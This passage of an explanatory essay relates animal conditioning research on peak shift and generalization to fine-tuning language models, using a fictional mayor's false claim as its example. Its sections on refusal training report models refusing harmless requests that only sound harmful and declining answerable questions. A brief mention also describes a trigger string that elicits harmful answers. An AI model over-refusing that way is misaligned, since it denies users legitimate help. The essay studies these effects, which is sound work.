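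The amount of training also affects peak shift. In a 1966 study by Herbert Terrace, which Gray summarizes, all four pigeons showed peak shift after 30 sessions of discrimination training, but only two did after 45 sessions and one after 60. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that peak shift can be a feature of incomplete learning, so a test early in training could find a shift that more training would remove.

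### An S- on each side

If one S- shifts the peak away from itself, the effects of two on opposite sides of S+ should cancel and leave the peak at S+. Hanson (1961) tested this with pigeons in *Stimulus generalization following three-stimulus discrimination training*, rewarding the middle of three wavelengths, and the peak stayed at S+.

In *When time matters*, Alcalá, Lee and Urcelay (2026) used the same arrangement with people. Their online participants watched a machine that displayed colored rectangles, and pressed a button when they expected lightning. Lightning followed an aqua rectangle on 9 of its 12 appearances. It never followed a slightly greener or slightly bluer rectangle, each three small steps of hue from the aqua. The participants then rated how likely lightning was for 15 colors, ranging from 10 steps greener to 10 steps bluer. Among the 174 people whose data the researchers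 kept, the average rating peaked at the aqua S+ and fell on both sides. The pattern was the same in a second experiment with 250 new participants, which counted button presses instead of ratings.

Alcalá and colleagues had not expected peak shift, since on Spence's theory the inhibition from the two sides should cancel out. They add that two flanking S- give people no reason to adopt a rule such as "the greener, the likelier". Their statistical model fixed the peak at S+ in advance, so only the plain averages are evidence of where it fell. They also excluded people who had not learned to respond more to S+ than to the two S-, so the gradient describes only successful learners.

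The gradients were not quite symmetrical. People responded more to colors on the green side than to colors equally far away on the blue side, and they mistook greener rectangles for the S+ more often. The two S- were the same number of steps from S+, but people evidently did not see the steps as equal. Similarly, contrast examples that a developer judges equally close to the target question could easily be unequally close for the model.

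The researchers were mainly interested in delay. When lightning came eight seconds after the rectangle disappeared, the gradient tended to be wider, mostly on the green side. Fine-tuning has no obvious equivalent to this delay, because each training example contains both the question and the answer.

For Reyes, contrasts on two sides could be a question that keeps her name and changes the event ("Did Anna Reyes report a bribery scheme?") and one that keeps the event and changes the person ("Did Victor Hale go to jail for bribery?"). Training on only one of them leaves the other direction unprotected. *Odour generalisation and detection dog training* (Caldicott, Pike and colleagues, 2024), a review for people who train dogs to find explosives and drugs, concludes that the curve narrows further as the two S- move closer to S+. It also warns that a peak that has moved far from S+ may weaken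 the response to stimuli between S+ and S-. A dog could then miss a real explosive, and a corrected model could miss a paraphrase of the target question that resembles a contrast example.

### Suppressing a response

The animals or people in all these experiments learned to do something new. Training can also suppress an existing behavior, as correcting a language model suppresses its false claim.

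In *Stimulus Generalization of the Effects of Punishment* (1964), Honig and Slivka rewarded pigeons for pecking at seven wavelengths from 490 to 610 nanometers until the birds pecked about equally at all of them. They then added a brief electric shock for pecks at the middle wavelength, 550, while continuing to give food at every wavelength. At first the birds pecked less across the whole range. With more training, pecking recovered at the other wavelengths and the drop narrowed around 550. The six unpunished colors served as contrasts, because the birds could still peck at them and get food without a shock. A developer who stopped training at the equivalent early stage would see the punished response fall but might not notice that similar responses had fallen too.

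The inhibition that comes from an S- is harder to measure. If S+ and S- lie on the same scale, moving away from one also changes the distance to the other. Jenkins and Harrison therefore looked for "a more direct method", which is to vary a feature of S- that S+ doesn't have. For example, S+ can be a blank white disk and S- the same disk with a vertical line on it. Tilting the line takes the stimulus further from S- without bringing it any closer to S+. Pigeons trained this way peck least at the vertical line and more as it tilts. This dip appeared reliably in the number of pecks only in birds with at least four sessions of discrimination training. Relative to overall pecking, it became steeper with more training.

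The choice of contrast examples depends on how widely inhibition spreads. A few examples might protect many questions if it spreads widely, but each one protects little beyond itself if it spreads narrowly.

*Olfactory experience shapes the evaluation of odour similarity in ants* (Perez, Nowotny and colleagues, 2016) found that learning about an odor spread narrowly in ants. The researchers used four chemicals called aldehydes, with chains of six, seven, eight and nine carbon atoms. The more two of these chemicals differ in chain length, the less alike they smell. Some ants learned that one odor came with sugar water. Others also learned that an odor two carbons longer or shorter came with bitter quinine. After 12 trials and a 15-minute wait, the researchers presented all four odors and recorded whether the ants extended their mouthparts.

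Ants trained with only an S+ all responded to it, and they responded about as often to an odor that differed from it by one carbon. Ants trained with both odors responded to the S+ about 76% of the time and to the S- about 3%. They also responded less to the odor between the two, but they kept responding to odors on the side of the S+ away from the S-. The S- therefore reduced generalization only on its own side, as the extension of Shepard's reasoning predicts.

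The fall from 100% to about 76% at S+ is a drawback, as ants that also had to learn the S- learned the S+ more slowly and less completely. The equivalent in a correction would be a model whose other facts about Reyes are unchanged but which still sometimes asserts the target claim.

Perez and colleagues couldn't observe inhibition directly, so they inferred it from a formula. Instead of subtracting inhibition from excitation as Spence did, they multiplied two probabilities:

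$$R(x)=G_{\sigma}(x)\times\left[1-G_{\sigma'}(x)\right]$$

*G* is a bell curve with a maximum of 1. The excitation curve is centered on S+ with width σ, and the inhibition curve on S- with width σ′. An ant responds if the odor excites it and doesn't also inhibit it. This model fitted the data better than subtracting inhibition from excitation did.

In one of the four pairings, octanal (eight carbons) was S+ and hexanal (six) was S-. The fitted widths were 1.68 carbons for excitation and 1.49 for inhibition. With these widths, the formula gives responses of 17% to heptanal (seven carbons), 59% to octanal and 73% to nonanal (nine), so the fitted curve shows a peak shift. The ants actually responded similarly to octanal and nonanal, a weaker effect that Perez and colleagues call area shift.

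The inhibition curve was narrower than the excitation curve in all four pairings, with widths of 0.73 to 1.49 carbons against 1.61 to 1.74. But the fit estimated two widths from eight data points and assumed that both curves reached 100%. Alcalá and colleagues cite earlier research for the view that inhibition typically spreads more widely than excitation. Both could be right, since Perez and colleagues suggest that a worse punishment or more S- trials could have widened the inhibition curve, even beyond the excitation curve. So it seems unwise to count on one contrast example to protect many of its neighbors.

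### Whether a nearer contrast is always better

The pigeons that heard an unrewarded 950-hertz tone had the steepest gradient, meaning their responding fell fastest as the test tones grew less like the rewarded one. The extension of Shepard's reasoning ranks the groups' gradients in the same order. A study of mice complicates the rule.

Fiocchi, van Dorp and colleagues (2024), in *Discrimination training affects stimulus generalization in mice during Pavlovian eyeblink conditioning*, played mice a 10-kilohertz tone followed by a puff of air to the eye, until the mice began to close the eye before the puff came. The mice also heard a second tone that was never followed by a puff. This tone was 4 kilohertz for eight mice, 9 for another eight and 9.5 for a third group, of which six mice survived to the test. Each group trained for 18 days, with 105 trials of each tone per day. Over the next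 four days, the researchers played 14 tones between 2 and 20 kilohertz and measured how far the eye closed, from 0 (fully open) to 1 (a full blink).

| S- | Trials with a blink, last training day: S+ | S- | Eye closure in the test: 10 kHz (S+) | 2 kHz | 20 kHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 kHz | 70% | 33% | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 9 kHz | 66% | 56% | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 9.5 kHz | 67% | 51% | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

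The most distant S- produced the steepest gradient. Between the 10-kilohertz and 2-kilohertz tones, eye closure fell by 77% in the mice trained with a 4-kilohertz S-, by 35% with 9 kilohertz and by 47% with 9.5. The paper's abstract seems to describe the opposite result, with more generalization when S+ and S- were further apart, but that conflicts with the measurements and most of the discussion.

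The evidence is weaker for how often the mice blinked than for how far they closed the eye. The share of trials with a blink fell from 73% to 30% between 10 and 2 kilohertz in the mice with the 4-kilohertz S-, and by only about 10 to 15 percentage points in the others. But the difference in shape between the three gradients was not statistically significant for blink frequency (p = 0.12), while it was clearly significant for eye closure.

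One explanation is that the mice hardly learned the difficult discriminations. On the last day of training, mice with the 4-kilohertz S- blinked at a rate 37 percentage points higher on S+ trials than on S- trials. The gap was 9 points with the 9-kilohertz S- and 16 points with the 9.5-kilohertz one. A 9.5-kilohertz tone is 5% away from S+, which is near the limit of what mice can tell apart, and an S- that sounds much the same as S+ can't teach the mice where to stop blinking.

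The training data on eye closure show more learning than "hardly learned" suggests. By the last day, every group was closing the eye much less to its S- (0.14 to 0.24) than to S+ (0.43 to 0.46). The difference at 9.5 kilohertz was no longer detectable in the test, when the mice heard many other tones as well, so what those mice learned may have been real but fragile.

Another possible explanation is that the distant S- reduced blinking only at tones near it. The groups differed most at 2 kilohertz, which is closer on a musical scale to 4 than to 10, so mice with the 4-kilohertz S- had practised not blinking at a fairly similar tone. The three groups were much closer together at 20 kilohertz, on the other side of S+. Because no mice trained without an S-, the experiment can't show whether the near S- tones limited the spread of blinking at all.

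Another possible drawback of near contrasts is a larger peak shift. Weinberg (1973) rewarded rats during a sound of 14 clicks per second (the S+) and used 18, 36 or 72 clicks per second, or no sound, as the S-. The closer the S- was to the S+, the larger the peak shift. Spence predicted this relationship, but Gray couldn't see it in Hanson's averages.

The evidence suggests that near contrasts are the most informative if the learner masters them, and that far contrasts still keep the learned response from spreading to cases similar to them. It is therefore worth checking during training whether the model answers its own contrast examples correctly. If it still gets "Did Anna Reyes report a bribery scheme?" wrong after many repetitions, that example isn't yet preventing errors on other questions.

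### Making a hard contrast easier to learn

When two stimuli are hard to tell apart, it can help to start training with an easier pair. Douglas Lawrence, in *The Transfer of a Discrimination Along a Continuum* (1952), trained rats to choose between two shades of gray. Rats that began with very different shades and then moved on to similar ones did better on the similar shades than rats trained only on those. A common explanation is that the easy version teaches the animal which feature matters, and that this knowledge carries over to the harder one.

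For the mice, this would mean starting with a 4-kilohertz S- and moving it up towards 9.5 as they mastered each step. Fiocchi and colleagues didn't try that, but they speculate that an S- of 7 or 8 kilohertz would have given a slightly steeper gradient than 9 or 9.5, and that longer training might have helped.

Terrace tried to prevent mistakes on the S- altogether. In *Discrimination Learning With and Without "Errors"* (1963), he taught pigeons to peck at a red disk but not at a green one. He introduced the green light almost as soon as the birds had learned to peck. At first it was dim and very brief, and he gradually made it brighter and longer until it differed from the red light only in color. These birds hardly ever pecked at green. Birds that first had long training on red alone, or that saw the green light at full strength from the start, made many errors before they stopped.

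In a 1964 study, Terrace found no peak shift after this errorless training. In another study in Gray's review, Yarczower and colleagues also found that the shift disappeared when they arranged the rewards so that pigeons pecked about equally often at both stimuli. Perhaps the shift comes from having to hold back a response, which birds trained without errors never had to do.

Timing may also matter. Gray describes an unpublished study in which Clarkson introduced the S- without first training pigeons on the S+ alone. Clarkson found no peak shift and suggested that the lack of preliminary training was the reason. Gray then gave his own birds that training, and they showed no shift either, so the timing of the S- can't be the whole explanation. But Terrace's finding that pigeons made the fewest errors when the S- was introduced early doesn't depend on peak shift.

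Fine-tuning differs in that the model already answers most contrast questions correctly before the correction, and errors on them appear only as the replacement answer spreads. A developer could mix contrast examples into the training from the first step, before the model begins to deny that Reyes reported the bribery, or add them afterwards to correct the errors. Terrace's results favor including them from the start, although his experiments used pigeons and two colors.

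## Why a correction spreads to similar questions

Spence's theory and Shepard's law both depend on distances between stimuli, which are hard to define for questions. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule that needs only a list of the features two stimuli share. It describes how conditioning changes from one trial to the next. Machine learning researchers call a nearly identical formula the delta rule.

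### Four features of one question

In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, each feature of a stimulus has a weight, and the response *R* is the sum of the weights of the features present. After a trial, the weight of every feature that was present changes by

$$\Delta w=\alpha(\lambda-R)$$

Here λ is the strongest response that the reinforcement can support, set to 1 in what follows, and α is a small number that controls the speed of learning. The difference λ − *R* is the error. Learning is fast while the error is large and stops when it reaches zero.

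Suppose a developer trains the model to refuse the target question, "Did Anna Reyes go to jail for bribery?", and uses no contrast examples. The question has four features:

- P, the person, present in any question about Reyes
- C, the accusation words, such as "bribery" and "jail"
- Q, the question form, which all questions have
- X, the exact proposition that Reyes went to jail for bribery

All four weights start at zero, because the model doesn't yet refuse. If α is 0.1, the error on the first training example is 1, so each weight rises to 0.1 and the response to 0.4. The error is now 0.6, so the second example adds 0.06 to each weight and brings the response to 0.64. The third brings it to 0.784. After *n* examples the response is 1 − 0.6ⁿ, or 0.994 after ten. The four weights stay equal and their sum approaches 1, so each one approaches 1/4.

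Adding up the weights gives the strength of refusal for any other question.

| Question | Features present | Refusal strength |
|---|---|---|
| Did Anna Reyes go to jail for bribery? | P, C, Q, X | 1 |
| Did Reyes report the bribery? | P, C, Q | 3/4 |
| What office does Anna Reyes hold? | P, Q | 1/2 |
| Did Victor Hale go to jail for bribery? | C, Q | 1/2 |
| What is the boiling point of water? | Q | 1/4 |

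A paraphrase of the target question has all four features and gets the full refusal, as it should. But only a quarter of that refusal depends on the proposition the developer wanted to correct. More training on the target question wouldn't help, because the error is already zero. Stopping early wouldn't help either, because the refusal for the question about Hale is half as strong as the target's at every step.

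The weights are equal because nothing in the training shows which feature matters. Jenkins and Harrison's pigeons were in a similar position when the tone played constantly, because everything else in the box was also present whenever food came. Contrast examples would lower the weights of P, C and Q, but this correction includes none.

Equal weights are also an assumption, because in the full rule α can differ between features, and a more noticeable feature gains weight faster. If P gained weight twice as fast as the others, it would end at 2/5 and each of the others at 1/5. Refusal strength would then be 3/5 for the question about Reyes's office and 2/5 for the one about Hale. That would fit Chen and colleagues' evidence that sharing a subject matters more than sharing a relation.

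### The matching equation for neural networks

To see how a single training step affects other questions, write each question as a list *x* of four ones and zeros, one for each feature. A step of training on question *x*ᵤ changes the response to another question *x*ₒ by

$$\Delta R(x_o)=\alpha\,(x_o\cdot x_u)\,(1-R(x_u))$$

The product *x*ₒ · *x*ᵤ counts the features the two questions share. The change is therefore a step size times a similarity times an error.

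Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, break down a step of fine-tuning in much the same way:

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x_o)\,\mathcal{K}(x_o,x_u)\,\mathcal{G}(x_u,y_u)$$

The symbols mean the following:

- *x*ᵤ is the training question, *y*ᵤ is the token it should produce, and *x*ₒ is any question whose answer one wants to observe.
- π(· | *x*ₒ) is the list of probabilities the model gives to every possible next token after *x*ₒ. The left side is the change in their logarithms.
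- η is the learning rate, the counterpart of α.
- 𝒢 is the error on the training question. For ordinary fine-tuning it is the model's current probabilities minus a list with 1 for the wanted token and 0 for all others. The minus sign in front of η reverses this to "wanted minus current", like 1 − *R*.
- 𝒦 is the similarity. The model computes a raw score for each token before converting the scores into probabilities, and the gradient of a score is the list of its sensitivities to each parameter. 𝒦 is a table of products between the gradients at *x*ₒ and those at *x*ᵤ. A large entry means that the parameter changes that raise a token's score after one question also raise a token's score after the other.
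- 𝒜 converts changes in raw scores into changes in log-probabilities. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, a gain for one token is a loss for others.

The equation uses ≈ because it omits terms that are negligible when the learning rate is small. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls 𝒜, 𝒦 and 𝒢 the normalizing, similarity and updating terms. In the four-feature model, the gradient of the response is the list of features, so 𝒦 is the number of shared features and the two accounts agree.

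They also agree about where training ends, in one special case. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, review a known result for extremely wide networks, in which 𝒦 stays constant during training. If such a network has one output that starts near zero, and it trains to the end on a single example with squared error, its output for another question is

$$f(x_o)=\frac{\mathcal{K}(x_o,x_u)}{\mathcal{K}(x_u,x_u)}\,y_u$$

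With *y*ᵤ = 1 and shared features as the measure of similarity, this gives 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 again.

### Where the likeness to conditioning ends

A psychologist using the Rescorla-Wagner rule chooses the features in advance. In a language model, the similarity between two questions depends on the model's parameters, and nobody can determine it from the wording. The similarity can also be negative, which is impossible with features that are only present or absent. When it is negative, training the model to refuse one question makes it less likely to refuse the other.

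An answer is also usually many tokens long, and each token has its own error and its own similarities. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes only the first token, citing earlier evidence that it largely determines whether a model refuses. This shortcut seems reasonable for refusals and for denials that begin with "No", but less so for a replacement answer that states the true fact in a full sentence.

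The most practical difference is that, as training continues, the delta rule stops when the response reaches 1, while fine-tuning always has some error left to correct because the wanted token's probability never quite reaches 1. Suppose a simplified model can only refuse or answer, starts with a 1% chance of refusing any question, and adds its feature weights to the log-odds of refusing, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Raising the chance of refusing the target question from 1% to 99% increases the log-odds by 9.2, or 2.3 for each of the question's four features. The log-odds of refusing any other question rise by 2.3 for each feature it shares with the target.

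| Features shared with the target | Refusals when the target reaches 99% | Refusals when the target reaches 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 | 9% | 24% |

The last stretch of training barely changes the model's response to the target question, but it raises the refusal rate on the question about Reyes's office from 50% to 91%. Progress is slow by then because the error is small, but the rise in refusals is still a reason to stop training once the model no longer makes the target claim.

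Two questions equally similar to the target can be damaged very differently, because the damage also depends on how likely the model was to refuse each one before training. If the model had begun with a 0.01% chance of refusing the question about Reyes's office, training it to refuse the target question 99% of the time would have raised that chance only to about 1%.

None of these figures is a forecast for a real model. Ren describes this kind of theory as closer to physics than to mathematics, in that it is meant to explain typical behavior approximately and offers few guarantees.

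### Paris and Madrid

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, measured this kind of similarity in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. They compared the parameter changes for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" with those for unlearning "The capital of Spain is Madrid". The cosine similarity, which is 1 if two sets of changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.84. They describe this as unlearning Madrid "84% as strongly" as Paris.

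The four features alone would lead us to expect less spread. The two sentences share a relation and a form but differ in the country and the exact proposition, so their cosine similarity would be 0.5. Sondej and Yang's explanation is that most of what is active inside the model as it answers isn't specific to the fact. Many changes would make "Paris" less likely, such as damaging the model's grasp of what "capital" means or its knowledge that an answer should follow "is". In a real model, then, features like Q and C may greatly outnumber features like X.

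More distant facts overlapped much less, at about 8% for the statement that diamond contains carbon, for example. But the fact about Paris itself also overlapped less when Sondej and Yang wrote it in another language, at 54% in German, 48% in Spanish, 16% in Russian and 4% in Portuguese. Unlearning the English sentence would therefore seem to affect the fact about Madrid far more than the Portuguese sentence about Paris. Similarly, a correction about Reyes could leave the model wrongly refusing to say whether Hale went to jail, while still repeating the false claim about Reyes to someone who asks in Portuguese.

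These numbers compare the directions of parameter changes. They don't measure how many facts the model lost, and they come from a few sentences and one small model. Such comparisons may still be useful. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) introduces *GradSim*, which also uses the cosine similarity of gradients, but as an indicator of whether an edit will spread to the facts that should change with it. For example, an edit to Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship might also change the model's answer about what language he speaks. If the same kind of overlap spreads both wanted and unwanted changes, a developer can't simply minimize it.

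Gradients take a lot of computation for large models. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) instead compares the model's internal activations, which takes only one forward pass (a single run of the model, without training) for each fact. Either measure could replace embedding distances when choosing which questions most need testing.

### Damage close to what the model forgot

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct in *RippleBench*. They used 352,961 multiple-choice questions that ranged from closely to distantly related to the biology topics they wanted the model to forget. With every method, accuracy fell most near the target topic and less further away, although the shape of the decline varied by method. The curves were nearly identical in three other models, so Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the spread depends more on the unlearning method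 than on the model.

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, worked out how fast such damage should fall in a case simple enough for exact mathematics. They considered a linear regression that has to forget one training example, *x*_f, by gradient ascent, which increases the error on that example. They compared the result with a model retrained from scratch without it. For any example *x*_q that the model was supposed to keep, the expected extra loss is

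$$\langle x_q,x_f\rangle^2\cdot c\,\sigma^2+\text{a small remainder}$$

The angle brackets stand for the overlap between the two examples, the same product as *x*ₒ · *x*ᵤ above. σ² is the amount of noise in the data, and *c* depends on the forgotten example and on the number and size of the steps, but not on *x*_q. The remainder shrinks as the number of training examples grows.

Damage that grows with the square of the overlap is consistent with the earlier equations, because each prediction moves in proportion to the overlap and the loss is the square of the error. The damage to questions that share three, two or one of the target's features would be in the ratio 9 to 4 to 1, so it would be greatest for the questions most similar to the target.

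Continuing to train on the examples the model should keep may only partly fix this. Dolgova and Stich analyzed this remedy for another form of unlearning, which gives the forgotten examples random labels, in a model with at least as many parameters as training examples. Training on all the kept examples brought the model's answers to them back into line with those of the retrained model, but it didn't do the same for new examples that resembled the forgotten ones. A new example can be partly a combination of kept examples and partly a combination of forgotten ones. The second part stays wrong because the random labels made the model's output for it uncertain, and training on the kept examples doesn't correct that.

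If language models behave similarly, a model trained to answer "Did Reyes report the bribery?" correctly could still answer "Who first told the police about the scheme?" incorrectly. A test that reuses the training questions would not detect the error.

Dolgova and Stich's experiments are on images. When they made a network that reads handwritten digits forget the 9s, the other digits lost more accuracy the closer their internal representations were to those of the 9s. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, they replaced the random labels with the predictions of a small network trained on similar kept images. This brought the unlearned model much closer to the retrained one, especially on images like the forgotten ones. So the answer the model learns to give for a forgotten example also affects its answers for similar examples. The comparison with Reyes is loose because the developer wants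 a true or at least harmless answer, whereas Dolgova and Stich wanted the answers of a model that had never seen the deleted images.

### New facts that turn up in other answers

Training on a new statement can also push its words into unrelated answers. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained a model on a fanciful text that ended by associating joy with the color vermilion. Afterwards the model used "vermilion" to describe sand, polluted water and human skin. They call this **priming**, a psychology term for when one experience influences the response to a later, related one.

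Sun and colleagues tested 1,320 such texts, one at a time. Each contained one of 12 keywords, which were colors, places, jobs or foods. Each text appeared in 20 to 40 consecutive batches while the model was training on other material. The researchers then measured how much more probable the keyword became as the next word in sentences on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is". This effect, called priming, also occurred when the theme was different, but it was much weaker. That is roughly what we would expect if priming depends on shared features, since two sentences about color have more in common than a sentence about color and one about jobs.

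The best predictor of priming was how low a probability the model assigned to the keyword in its text before training. Keywords with a probability below about 1 in 1,000 caused priming, and more probable ones caused very little. The pattern held in the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and in PaLM 2 it appeared after only three presentations of a text.

The learning-dynamics equation only partly accounts for this. An improbable word produces a larger error than a probable one, but the error is already close to its maximum at 1 in 1,000, so the first training step would be about the same size for a word at 1 in 100,000. The total amount of learning differs more, because raising a word to even odds takes an increase of 11.5 in its log-odds if it starts at 1 in 100,000, but only 2.2 if it starts at 1 in 10. If this difference were the explanation, priming should increase as the model memorizes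 the text. It did in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and Sun and colleagues say they still don't know the mechanism.

They do have evidence that the improbability of the keyword is a cause of priming. They rewrote the 48 texts with the strongest priming, adding intermediate phrases that led up to the keyword and made it less surprising. This reduced priming by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the other two models, and the models still learned the texts. Discarding the largest 8% of the parameter updates reduced priming by a median of 96% in PaLM 2.

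Surprise can't fully explain priming, however. In an earlier paper, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) trained a model on false paragraphs, one of which contained the claim that mammals arrived 79 million years ago. The model then used the number 79 in answers about how fast mammals run. Scrambled versions of such paragraphs caused much less priming, although their keywords must have been hard to predict too.

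This suggests checking, before training on a correction, how likely the model already is to give the replacement answer. A model that normally answers questions about mayors is probably very unlikely to refuse one, whereas "No" is a common answer to a yes-or-no question. A refusal might therefore spread further than a "No", but that is a guess, because these experiments used whole paragraphs and single keywords.

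### Refusals that spread and refusals that don't

Lu and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in refusal training. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary requests and 1,000 harmful ones paired with refusals. The two larger models came to refuse more than 90% of harmful requests, but all three also refused more than 20% of safe requests that sounded harmful, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). In the equation, 𝒦 between the harmful and the harmful-sounding requests was high and hardly changed during training, so the models were learning to refuse without getting better at separating the two groups. During training, the smallest model's probability of refusing even ordinary requests temporarily rose to about 10%.

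*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports a similar problem with questions of fact. The training data contained refusals for 1,000 questions that a model had answered falsely and the original answers to 1,000 that it had answered correctly. After training, Llama refused 82% of other questions that had drawn the same type of false answer, as intended, but it also refused 29.5% of the questions it could have answered correctly. The training worked poorly for a second type of false answer, because the internal representations of those answers varied too much for refusals learned on some to carry over to others.

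Wang and colleagues got a different result when they trained models similar to GPT-2 on the biographies of 10,000 fictional people, each with six attributes such as birth city and employer. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about 5,000 of these people and to reply "I don't know" to questions about strangers. In one series of tests, they varied how many of the six attributes appeared in the refusal examples. If refusals spread through shared features, learning to say "I don't know" about a stranger's employer should also have produced some refusals about a stranger's birth city, but they found almost no such spread.

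This doesn't contradict the four-feature model, which had no contrast examples. Refusals were 12% of Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning data, and most of the rest were questions about known people, paired with correct answers. For any attribute missing from the refusals, the data contained thousands of examples showing that questions about it should be answered and none showing that they should be refused.

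Refusals did spread from strangers to known people. Wang and colleagues linked surnames to attributes so that, for example, people with the same surname often shared a birthplace. As they strengthened the link, the models answered fewer questions about known people correctly, and nearly all the lost answers became "I don't know". Perhaps a model that can guess the answer from a surname learns less about each individual, and so represents a known person and a stranger with the same surname more similarly. The equivalent risk for Reyes would be greatest for other facts that the model has inferred from her being a mayor rather than learned about her in particular.

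How much two tasks overlap can also depend on the order a model learned them in. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained small two-layer networks to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, with worked examples showing which one to copy. Some networks saw both tasks equally often from the start. Others began with 90% of one task and moved gradually to an even mix. The researchers then trained each network to refuse one task, and included the other task as 10% of the examples so the network wouldn't forget it.

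Networks that had started with mostly one task refused only the task they were trained to refuse, whichever of the two it was. Networks that had learned both tasks together also refused the task they were supposed to keep, especially early in the refusal training. This comparison includes all 100 networks that started with mostly one task but only 22 of the 100 trained evenly, because the other 78 had not mastered both tasks.

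The networks also differed internally. Bruijns and colleagues disabled one component, the attention block in the second layer. In the evenly trained networks, accuracy fell to 51.9% on copying the first symbol and 42.9% on copying the last, so both tasks depended on that component. In the other networks, accuracy fell to 2.1% on the first task but stayed at 99.1% on the second, so the two tasks used largely separate mechanisms.

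This is hard to reconcile with Rinberg and colleagues' suggestion that the spread depends mainly on the unlearning method. The curves for the four language models they compared may have matched because the models had probably learned from broadly similar text. Bruijns and colleagues' networks are tiny by comparison, but a developer who has measured how a correction spreads in one model should still repeat the test before making the same correction in another.

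## Why a correction can reach questions that are not similar

In the four-feature model, a refusal spreads from the target question to another question only through features they share. Some errors may not fit that account. After learning to refuse the question about Reyes's jail term, a model might also refuse to say who runs her town, even though that question need not mention her name, jail or bribery. It might also become more reluctant to answer unrelated questions that merely sound risky. These errors could occur because the model has inferred a rule, because different kinds of refusal rely on the same internal mechanisms, or because narrow training has changed the model's general behavior.

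### Rules in rats, pigeons and people

To find out whether a learner has inferred a rule, an experimenter needs a test on which the rule and the shared features lead to opposite responses. Maes, De Filippo and colleagues (2015), in *Feature- versus rule-based generalization in rats, pigeons and humans*, built one from pairs of signals. Their rats got water for pressing a lever during either of two signals alone, but not during both together. With a second pair, the rats got water only when both signals came together. The rule in each case was that the two signals together had the opposite outcome to each signal alone.

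The rats learned both patterns. The researchers then gave them two new signals, one at a time, which led to water for half the rats and to nothing for the other half. Finally, the rats received the two new signals together. A rat that had learned the "opposites" rule would have pressed often if the separate signals had led to nothing, and rarely if they had led to water. None of the 24 rats followed the rule, but 26 of 48 people who played a similar game for gold coins did. In another experiment, which used Chinese characters as the signals, none of six pigeons followed the rule, but 16 of 25 people did.

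Maes and colleagues warn against concluding that rats and pigeons can't learn rules. The opposites rule is hard even for people, and the animals saw few examples of it. In earlier work they cite, pigeons learned to judge whether two pictures were the same or different, but only after training on many pictures. If variety has the same effect on a language model, 50 different questions about Reyes that all end in a refusal might teach it a rule about her more readily than one question repeated 50 times.

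People also don't apply a rule every time they could. In *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, Lee and Livesey (2018) asked students to sort pictures of nine colored circles by which of two invented artists had made them. One artist's circles were slightly bluer than the other's, and one artist's were slightly larger. The researchers told each student to attend to either color or size. The test included pictures with much more extreme colors or sizes than those in training.

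One group of students had learned a difference that was useful on every test trial. They were most accurate on the most extreme pictures, even though they rated those pictures as the least typical of the artist. Similarity to the training pictures can't easily explain both results, because students who relied on it to choose correctly should also have rated the extreme pictures as typical.

For a second group, the rule was of little use on half the trials. On the other half, where it still worked, their accuracy rose for slightly extreme pictures and then fell for very extreme ones, which resembles peak shift. The fall narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.037, against a threshold of 0.033). It was clearer on trials just after one where the rule hadn't helped, but Lee and Livesey thought of that comparison only after seeing the data. Afterwards, 77 of the 89 people in this group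 could still pick out the correct rule. People who know a rule may therefore switch between using it and judging by similarity, and a model's errors could come from the same kind of mixture.

### "Refuse anything about this mayor"

Suppose the language model has learned a rule to refuse any question about Reyes. It would then refuse to name her office as reliably as it refuses the target question, but it would answer the question about Victor Hale normally. The four-feature model, trained without contrast examples, instead predicts equally strong refusals for the office and Hale questions, because the first shares the person and question form with the target question, and the second shares the accusation words and question form. A rule produces a generalization gradient with a step, where refusal is equally strong for all questions about Reyes and close to zero for questions about anyone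 else.

Ordinary fine-tuning can produce something like this step. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code and 6,000 of secure code. Only the requests for insecure code contained an unusual string of characters. The model then gave harmful answers to other questions only when they contained the string. A name could work the same way. If every refusal in the training data contains "Anna Reyes" and none of the contrast examples do, the name alone predicts when to refuse.

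However, a heavily weighted name is still a feature of the question, not a rule about the person. One can test which the model is using by asking about Reyes without naming her, for example as the mayor of her town. Refusals that depend on the name should then mostly disappear, so if the model still refuses, it is responding to who the question is about.

Denials could follow a different rule. Suppose the training data contain only the target question, answered "No", and "Did Anna Reyes report a bribery scheme?", answered "Yes". These questions differ in how bad they make Reyes look, so the model might learn to deny anything that makes a person look bad. It would then deny crimes that people really were convicted of, including crimes unrelated to bribery. If peak shift caused the denials instead, they should become less common as the crimes become less like the one in the target question.

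### Refusals that share internal machinery

A model can refuse because it doesn't know the answer or because it treats the request as unsafe. If both kinds of refusal depend on the same internal process, training that strengthens one might strengthen the other, even if the questions are very different.

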